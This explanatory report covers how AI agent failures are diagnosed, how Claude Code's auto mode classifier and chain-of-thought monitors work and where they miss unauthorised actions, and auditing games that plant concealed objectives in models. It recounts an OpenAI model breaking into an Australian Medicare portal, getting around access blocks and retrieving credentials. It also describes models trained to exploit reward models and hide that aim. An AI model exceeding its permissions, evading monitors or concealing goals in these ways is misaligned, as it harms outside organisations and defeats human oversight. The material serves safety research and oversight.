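Models can resolve many such cases if they can run the code. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a judge that decides whether the agent or the task caused a failed software run. The researchers tested three models, each with the text alone, with read-only access to files, and with a sandbox where it could run tests. GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Running code did not help every model, and weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes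 to the task.

This judge has a test run as a reference and only a few possible answers to choose from. To find the decisive step, a judge must choose among dozens or hundreds of steps, usually without a reference.

### The 2025 benchmarks

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, both built on GPT-4o. The runs average 22 recorded steps, and each has a label for the first decisive error.

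Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a reviewer names the exact step labelled as the error. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls even frontier models' step accuracy on Who&When "miserable". *AgenTracer*, which presents a small model trained for failure attribution, reports that leading reasoning models' accuracy on the task is generally below 10%.

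*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, which is to find every error in a run and name its type, whether or not the error was decisive. Its 148 records come from GAIA, whose questions require web research, and from a smaller version of SWE-bench. Four people with software debugging experience marked 841 errors. Labelling took about 30 minutes per GAIA record and 40 per SWE-bench record, or about 110 and 120 minutes with four rounds of checking included.

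The checkers changed the labels on 5% to 6% of the recorded calls they reviewed. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but the checkers were revising existing labels rather than labeling the calls from scratch.

The table shows how often models found the location of an error, and how often they got both the location and the type right.

| Model | GAIA: location | GAIA: both | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: both |
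|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 53.5% | 9.2% | Too long | Too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4% | 4.7% | Too long | Too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

"Too long" means that the records exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-4.1 located none of the errors in the SWE-bench records, even though its window was a million tokens and the average record was about 617,000 tokens long. Even when a record fits in the window, the model still has to connect, say, a note near the beginning with a wrong total much later.

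More reasoning helped o3 locate errors. On the GAIA records, it located 33.1% of errors at its lowest reasoning setting and 53.5% at its highest, given the same text.

### Newer models and longer runs

By August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash could identify the exact step that went wrong in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs, depending on how it read them (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *LongRCA Bench*). *LongRCA Bench* also introduced a harder test built from 1,140 failed runs on five benchmarks covering software, travel planning, websites and other everyday tasks. The same model, using the same reading methods, found the exact step in only 3% to 13% of those runs.

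The new runs average 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive error. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but not the hotel total, so the error remained in the final itinerary.

The researchers compared six ways of reading a record:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole record and names a step.
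- **Step by step:** it goes through the record in order, looking for the error.
- **Halving:** it decides which half contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half.
- **ECHO:** several analyses use context at different levels of detail and vote.
- **FALAT:** the model traces how decisions, tool results and messages depend on one another.
- **RCTA:** the model summarises pieces of the record to find suspicious steps, then returns to the original text of those steps. It also retrieves earlier instructions between agents, to check whether the error was already there.

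The table gives step accuracy. The first column covers all 1,140 runs, and the other columns cover a sample of 200, with 40 from each benchmark.

| Method | DeepSeek V4 Flash, all runs | DeepSeek V4 Flash, sample | GPT-5.6 Sol, sample | Kimi K3, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7.6% | 7.5% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Halving | 3.4% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
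| ECHO | 13.2% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 31.5% |

Random guessing on a run of median length (145 steps) would be right less than 1% of the time, so all the methods do better than chance. The best are still right less than a third of the time. With 200 runs, the margin of error on a score of 30% is about plus or minus six percentage points, so Kimi K3's small lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

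The method of reading the record made more difference than the choice of model. DeepSeek V4 Flash with RCTA scored 27.0%, ten points more than GPT-5.6 Sol reading the whole record at once. But Zhang and colleagues designed both RCTA and the benchmark, so an independent comparison might find a smaller advantage.

All six methods correctly named the responsible agent more often than the exact step. On the full set, RCTA named the right agent 51.1% of the time, and the other five methods did so 19.0% to 27.5% of the time. Always naming the role most often to blame in each benchmark would have scored 40.3%, higher than every method except RCTA, but nobody would know in advance which role that was.

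### Why the reading method matters

The charity example suggests why halving works badly. The first half contains a misspelled name that the agent fixed and a file operation that looks normal, while the second half contains the mismatch with the bank. A model that chooses the second half cannot return to step 3. A run of 145 steps needs seven or eight such choices. Even if each choice were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the search would end at the correct step in fewer than half of runs.

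A model that reads step by step has the opposite problem. At step 3, it has just seen the note about the two files, but nothing it has read so far shows that the total will be wrong. It may also stop too early, at the harmless error message in step 4.

Summaries shorten the record but can leave out the mistake. For example, a summary of the first three steps might be only "found and loaded the donations data". RCTA partly avoids this by going back to the original text. When the researchers replaced this stage with evenly spaced excerpts, step accuracy fell from 28.0% to 22.0%. Removing other parts of the method also lowered the score, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

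RCTA's search included the decisive step in the model's evidence more often than the model chose it. A model can therefore fail even when the relevant text is in a short selection, and a larger context window would not solve that problem.

The methods also differ in how much text the model has to process. Reading all at once processes the record once. Halving processes at most about twice the record's length, since each round covers half as much as the one before. Reading step by step can require far more. If every call includes all the steps so far, a run of 145 equally long steps means processing about as much text as reading the whole record 73 times, unless the model stops early. Zhang and colleagues did not give the methods equal amounts of computation, so RCTA's higher accuracy may partly come from using more.

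### Length and position

Errors are generally harder to locate in longer records, though the effect of length is difficult to separate from other differences between records. In TRAIL, the correlation between a record's length and a model's accuracy in locating errors was −0.38. In LongRCA Bench, all six methods did worse on every group of longer runs than on the shortest group. But accuracy didn't always fall as runs got longer, and RCTA's rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. The groups also contain different mixtures of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

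Comparing runs from the same benchmark removes some of that difference. In both the travel-planning runs and those from another benchmark of everyday tasks, all six methods did worse on the records with the most text than on those with the least. The number of steps after the decisive error had no consistent effect.

The position of the decisive error varies a good deal between datasets. It tends to come early in Who&When, but *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that it often came in the middle or later across 486 customer-service and software runs. A method that favours early steps could therefore score well on one dataset and poorly on the other.

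Researchers can control where an error occurs by inserting it themselves. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) restarted the agent from a random step in a mathematics run, with an instruction to make a particular kind of mistake. If the run then failed, that step was labelled as decisive. The paper also used sets with most of the errors near the start, the middle or the end, so that position could vary while the type of task stayed the same. The labels are uncertain because some runs might have failed without the inserted mistake.

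*Who&When Pro* creates 12,326 failed runs with a stricter procedure, which replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. *ReCast* (2026), which uses these runs, explains that the dataset includes only cases where the result changed from success to failure. This is close to the counterfactual test in reverse. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps, about as long as the charity example, and an inserted mistake may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes by itself.

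### How well people agree

For long runs that failed naturally, the reference answer comes from human judgement, and people often choose different steps. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the LongRCA runs. When two of them independently labelled the same run, they named the same role 66.1% of the time and exactly the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of these paired labels, the chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart.

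Experts then resolved the disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, including some that remained ambiguous. The failures in the benchmark are therefore probably clearer than those a developer would meet in practice. The students also used summaries by a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash to navigate the records. The summaries contained no verdicts, and the labels had to be based on the original text, but both the students and the DeepSeek model later tested on the same runs could miss an event that the summaries left out.

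Agreement looks much higher in some other datasets. In *TRAJDEBUG*, three people labelled each run, and at least two of them agreed on 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the software runs. But at least two of three people are more likely to agree than one particular pair, and the customer-service runs averaged only 29 steps.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for its main labels on 1,184 failed command-line runs. The two annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement.

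Some disagreement about where a run went wrong comes from differing definitions. Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each run: the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (around step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (around step 16). The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable, while Who&When uses the first decisive error. A reviewer who picks the correct step under one definition could therefore be several steps off under the other.

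The models' scores look less poor when compared with how often people agree. On the full LongRCA set, DeepSeek V4 Flash with RCTA matched the final label exactly in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. Pairs of students agreed exactly in 40.3% of cases and within five steps in 50.3%. The comparison is rough because experts had settled the labels the model had to match, and the student pairs came from only some of the runs. But if two careful people choose the same step less than half the time, one step number from a model is a weak basis for deciding what to fix. With a short list of candidate steps, each with the original text that supports it, a developer could check the evidence and test each candidate by rerunning the agent from that step.

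## Monitoring agents while they work

Reviewers usually read a transcript after the run, when the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. A monitor can check the agent during the run and stop an action before it happens. But it has to decide whether to intervene from an incomplete transcript, and quickly enough not to delay the work.

Anyone who builds a monitor has to choose what it reads, when it reads it, what a flag triggers and who sees the flags. Anthropic has explained its choices for Claude Code, its coding agent, in some detail.

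### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as an alternative, most actions go ahead without a request, and a model checks the risky ones. An action takes one of three routes:

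- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead unchecked. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the project's version history lets the user review them later.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a judge that decides whether to block the action. This includes most commands, web requests and the launch of helper agents.

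The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's first published tests, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its classification. It doesn't receive tool results either, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

When Anthropic left this text out, the classifier also became more accurate on actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

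The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier immediately decides whether to allow or block the action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons through it before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only on the few that don't.

When an action is blocked, the agent first receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. If the agent is running without a user available, the session ends instead.

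Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

### Before the action or after the session

A check before each action and a review after the session have different strengths.

| | Check before the action | Review after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Available evidence | The record so far | The whole record, including the consequences |
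| Time to decide | Very little, because the agent is waiting | As long as the reviewer can afford |
| What a flag can do | Prevent the action | Start a repair, warn those affected or improve the rules |
| Cost of a false alarm | An interruption to the agent's work | Some of the reviewer's time |

An early check can easily miss a mistake that looks harmless at the time, such as loading the wrong version of a file. A later reviewer can see the resulting error, but a long record makes its cause harder to find.

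Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused only six that auto mode let through. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. People also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

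These testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. The experiment is good evidence that people click through approval requests. But the commands were obviously dangerous, so it didn't test how well auto mode recognises a command that is dangerous only because the user didn't want it.

Anthropic also reviewed completed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and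 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the result depends on a model's grades. It does, however, measure harm in real projects.

### What the user allowed

Anthropic's first tests used three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own staff. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user would approve. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

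| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is based on only 52 overeager cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could also be higher because the set leaves out any case that nobody noticed.

Even if the classifier blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, false blocks can outnumber correct ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 ordinary actions and ten that exceed the user's permission. The classifier would block about eight of the ten and 40 of the ordinary actions, so only about one block in six would be correct. This is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block. An agent doing only ordinary work would reach its twentieth false block after about 5,000 actions on average.

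The 17% miss rate is a harder problem. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger, such as a command that would delete something, but mistook the user's words for permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it found outweighed the benefits.

In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers keep some branches on their own computers and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent tried to delete branches from the server.

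Here is an invented version in which only the user's message changes. The agent always issues the same command, which deletes from the server 12 branches whose names begin with "old-".

| What the user wrote | Did the user authorise the deletion? |
|---|---|
| "Delete the 12 branches on the server that start with old-." | Yes. The message gives the action, the place and the targets. |
| "Clean up old branches." | Not clearly. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. |
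| "Can we get rid of the old branches on the server?" | No. This is a question, and the user may want to discuss it first. |
| "Delete old-login from the server." | Only for one of the 12. |

The command is equally destructive in every row, so examining it more closely doesn't show whether the user authorised it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the user in the second row did mean the server, blocking the deletion is a false alarm, but one question to the user would resolve it. Approving the deletion by mistake could destroy a colleague's work.

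Helper agents make permission harder to trace. A helper receives its instructions from the main agent, but they look like the user's own to a monitor, so the helper may appear to have full permission for something the user never requested. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's words.

Some missing context is easy to look up, although a lookup can't reveal what the user had in mind. For example, copying code to a shared store can be routine if the store is private, but would leak the code if it is public. Anthropic now tells the classifier whether the destination is public or private and, before a command that might discard unsaved work, whether the project has any. The company made these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The changes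 helped cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

A stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* focused on that difficulty by placing permitted and forbidden targets close together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in auto mode, and Claude Opus labelled the 253 resulting actions as authorised or unauthorised, with human checks. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions (19.0%) and 22 of the 111 authorised ones (19.8%). A block therefore gave almost no information about whether the user had allowed the action.

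Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions took routes the classifier doesn't check. Yet among the 160 that should have reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. These rates suggest that its good results depend heavily on how clear the user's instructions are. They shouldn't be read as estimates for everyday use, where most permissions are less ambiguous.

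### What the agent's reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before they act. Auto mode's classifier ignores this text, but other monitors read it because it may reveal why an agent took an action that looks innocent. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI tested how much reading it helps monitors. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. It depends on both the monitor and the agent, since some agents' reasoning is easier to follow.

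OpenAI used 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to recognise that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the agent took.
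- **Outcome:** the researchers can reliably measure something about the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score is the square of the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is simply their product:

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

A monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1. Like balanced accuracy, the score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is of limited use for choosing which monitor to deploy. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released code for calculating the score, along with most of the test data.

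For example, the formula gives about 0.85 for auto mode's first stage alone and 0.83 for both stages together, based on its results on ordinary and overeager actions. The first stage alone scores slightly better, even though it would block about 21 times as many ordinary actions as the two stages together.

In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. More capable monitors also did better, and letting a monitor reason for longer helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning.

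Reading the reasoning didn't always work, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test that looks for reasoning about sycophancy. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these experiments, also cautions that written reasoning doesn't represent all of a model's computation. So although the text can contain strong evidence of misbehaviour, an innocent explanation there is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

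Asking the agent follow-up questions about its work also helped. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the agent wrote before replying, and monitors that saw only the replies improved less.

OpenAI ran these tests on models from 2025, including GPT-5 Thinking. Monitorability did not fall materially during two of OpenAI's large training runs, but the company warned that much larger runs might reduce it. The results therefore can't show how informative the reasoning is in later models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

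Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations does not conflict with these findings, because the two monitors have different purposes. Auto mode checks whether the user gave permission, which depends on what the user said, not on the agent's opinion. OpenAI's monitors were mostly used to work out what the agent had done and why. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, because an agent can take a harmful action without any suspicious reasoning, and its reasoning can reveal a bad intention before it does anything harmful.

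### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Its task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI used such questions in training and evaluation to teach models to find and interpret public information. The models were supposed to answer "using publicly published statistics", according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

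The model had trouble getting the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's medical records.

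Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent met blocks that were telling it "no" and found a way around them. That sequence alone doesn't show that a breach occurred. A researcher who can't open a table on one website may well find the same table in a published annual report, and a good research agent should do that too. A monitor that flagged every new attempt after a refusal would flag a lot of ordinary research.

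To tell the two apart, a monitor needs information showing that the assignment covered only published statistics and which material the website's owner meant to publish. Running commands on a government server looks suspicious even without this information. But an agent hired to test the server's security might have permission to run the same commands. Similarly, agents in some cybersecurity benchmarks are supposed to look for private information.

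OpenAI's review found activity at three other agencies, where the limits were less obvious.

| Agency | What OpenAI's models did | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through a public crime map and received configuration details and operational logs | Whether the bureau meant to let the map's users make these requests |
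| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics | The access policies of the agency that runs the system |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and separately tried without success to bypass access controls | Whether a failed attempt counts as a breach of the assignment |

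OpenAI acknowledged that it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible. Nobody can determine this from the model's transcript, because it depends on another organisation's policies.

People also reached different conclusions as more facts emerged. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially described the activity at these three agencies as apparently "entirely normal". A few days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for accessing government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Its account included the failed attempts to get past access controls.

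OpenAI's description of the Medicare breach also changed. In its first email to the Australian government, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

### Monitors, network logs and access limits

The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days after that. The government's own systems hadn't detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

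Only automated tools can review billions of runs, and this coverage is the strongest argument for using models as monitors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. As with a clean benchmark scan, the strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the review would have detected a breach.

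Monitors can also work much faster than OpenAI's retrospective review did. The company has since added real-time monitoring of models during training tests, with alarms for unauthorised internet activity. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, the new measures allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. Some of that improvement probably comes from a change in policy, since OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before reporting it and now says it will notify affected organisations even before it fully understands an incident.

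The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also extending its review of past agent tests back to November 2025. Real-time alarms can't find breaches that happened before the company installed them.

A monitor can still misinterpret what it reads. In a pilot review in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

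Network logs don't depend on the agent's account of its work. They can record which computers an agent contacted and when, including connections the agent leaves out of its written reasoning. In the Medicare case, a log would show that the agent had contacted the portal. But the agent had a legitimate reason to visit a site that publishes statistics, so a reviewer would also need to see what it had sent there and compare that with the assignment.

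Limiting an agent's access avoids much of this interpretation, because an agent can't misuse a connection it doesn't have. In *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, passes on advice to allow only the outgoing connections a system needs. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions as well as its monitoring after the Australian breaches, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

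The UK AI Security Institute has also chosen to combine access controls with monitoring. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes new controls on when agents in the institute's cybersecurity tests can reach the internet, and real-time monitoring meant to detect and block malicious activity.

Limiting an agent's access also has drawbacks. Anthropic notes that an isolated environment needs new settings for each new capability, and that any task requiring network access weakens the isolation. A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because a list for research on Australian health spending could reasonably include the portal. Giving the agent saved copies of public pages would have kept it away from the server, but it could not have used live charts or searched for anything missing from the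 copies.

Auto mode now has some fixed limits. Its classifier takes the user's instructions into account for most actions, but Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

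## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Scanners and monitors review what an agent has already done. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know what it might do in conversations it hasn't had yet. For example, a model could give sound advice on almost everything but slant its answers on one political subject. Someone investigating an incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, at least knows that something happened, but an auditor looking for a hidden tendency doesn't know whether it exists, what it is or what triggers it.

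Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so researchers can't tell how many an audit missed. They get around this by training a model to have a secret tendency and not to admit it, then giving it to auditors who know nothing about the training. Afterwards they compare the auditors' reports with the tendency they planted.

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and auditors try to find it. This gives an open-ended task a known answer, but the exercise is artificial. The auditors usually know that there is something to find. A behaviour planted by short, targeted training may leave clearer traces in the model than one that develops gradually. Researchers can also only plant faults they have thought of.

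### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden objective. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, which scores responses in imitation of human judgement. Anthropic made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It used invented documents to teach the chatbot about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

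The chatbot also exploited errors outside the 47. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, because nothing else connected the behaviours. Anthropic also trained it never to admit this aim.

The teams first investigated freely. Anthropic then showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams found the right cause and identified the 52 errors. In the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes.

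Only the three successful teams could search a sample of the model's training data. After finding the documents about reward models, a team could read the list of errors there or ask the model to recite them. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real fault may also have no small set of documents that explains it.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The team entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active, which led them to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, worked just as well.

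The autoencoder did better when the starting point was a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the data for such a recipe only returned more recipes, but the autoencoder features active while the model was writing one included some about reward-model errors. Anthropic switched those features on and off and confirmed that they were causing the model to add chocolate.

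### Anthropic's auditing agents

An agent can play an auditing game repeatedly because it can start each run without knowing the answer, whereas a person can play only once. Later in 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents, including an investigator that played the same game as the human teams.

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use a sparse autoencoder. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. It often stuck with an early theory. Anthropic then ran many investigations in parallel and pooled their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

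Pooling helps because one run may follow a clue that another ignored. If runs succeeded independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four would succeed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 0.43$$

With ten runs, the chance that at least one was right would be about 75%. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer also has to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones, so the pooled success rate can be well below that. Runs of the same model may also make the same mistakes.

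The other two agents had different tasks:

| Agent | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a hidden aim and its cause | 13% of single runs, 42% with pooling |
| Evaluation builder | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher had described | 88% of runs produced a test that told models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for any concerning conduct | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

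The evaluation builder was told the behaviour that the investigator had to discover. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent didn't have to explain a behaviour's cause, but it produced many possibly worrying transcripts that a person had to review. It also helped with the audit of Claude 4, where it found behaviours that nobody had planted.

Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same hidden-aim model. Anthropic took steps to limit the effect of this overlap, but the investigator may still have performed better than it would on an unfamiliar model.

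### AuditBench

Testing an auditing method on a single model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 target models for *AuditBench*. Each was trained from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

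For each behaviour, the researchers made four models by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to conceal it:

- **Teaching:** the model learned either from example conversations that showed the behaviour or from invented documents that described it.
- **Concealment:** the model either imitated answers that revealed nothing, or learned from both these answers and confessions marked as bad examples. The second method is called KTO.

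Concealment training was necessary because many models confessed without it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those taught with conversations on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A judge counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 12 additional tools against ordinary chat and ran each combination of tool and target 16 times, for a total of 11,648 audits.

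Several of the tools make the target write something other than a normal reply. With prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the target's answer and the target continues it. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With text completion, the target continues a piece of text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also had an automated version, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

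The auditor could also read summaries from Petri, an open-source tool that holds many test conversations with a model and has a judge score them. Five more tools, called white-box tools, read or altered the target's internal activity. Black-box tools use only the target's inputs and outputs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
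| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The target model's training affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. The easiest models to audit had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of these audits. It succeeded on 22.2% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, KTO. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

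Automated text completion has a high average success rate because of the models taught with documents, where it succeeded on 86.6% of audits with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. Since the four groups of models are the same size, these figures imply an average of about 31% on the models taught with conversations. An auditor of a real model doesn't know how a fault got there, so they can't tell which rate to expect.

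The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four points on models with KTO training. This surprised some readers of *AuditBench* on the forum LessWrong. One had expected tools that look inside a model to remain more useful, because the concealment training had targeted what the models wrote. Another replied that the result is mainly evidence against current white-box tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what might be possible. That seems right, though the planted behaviours should have been a fairly favourable test, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training may make models easier to audit.

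The success rates resemble sensitivity, but they don't measure false alarms. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer auditing an ordinary model would have to check all ten guesses and might find that none was right.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also collected each tool's output and asked a model to guess the behaviour from that alone, without an investigation. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several reasons for it.

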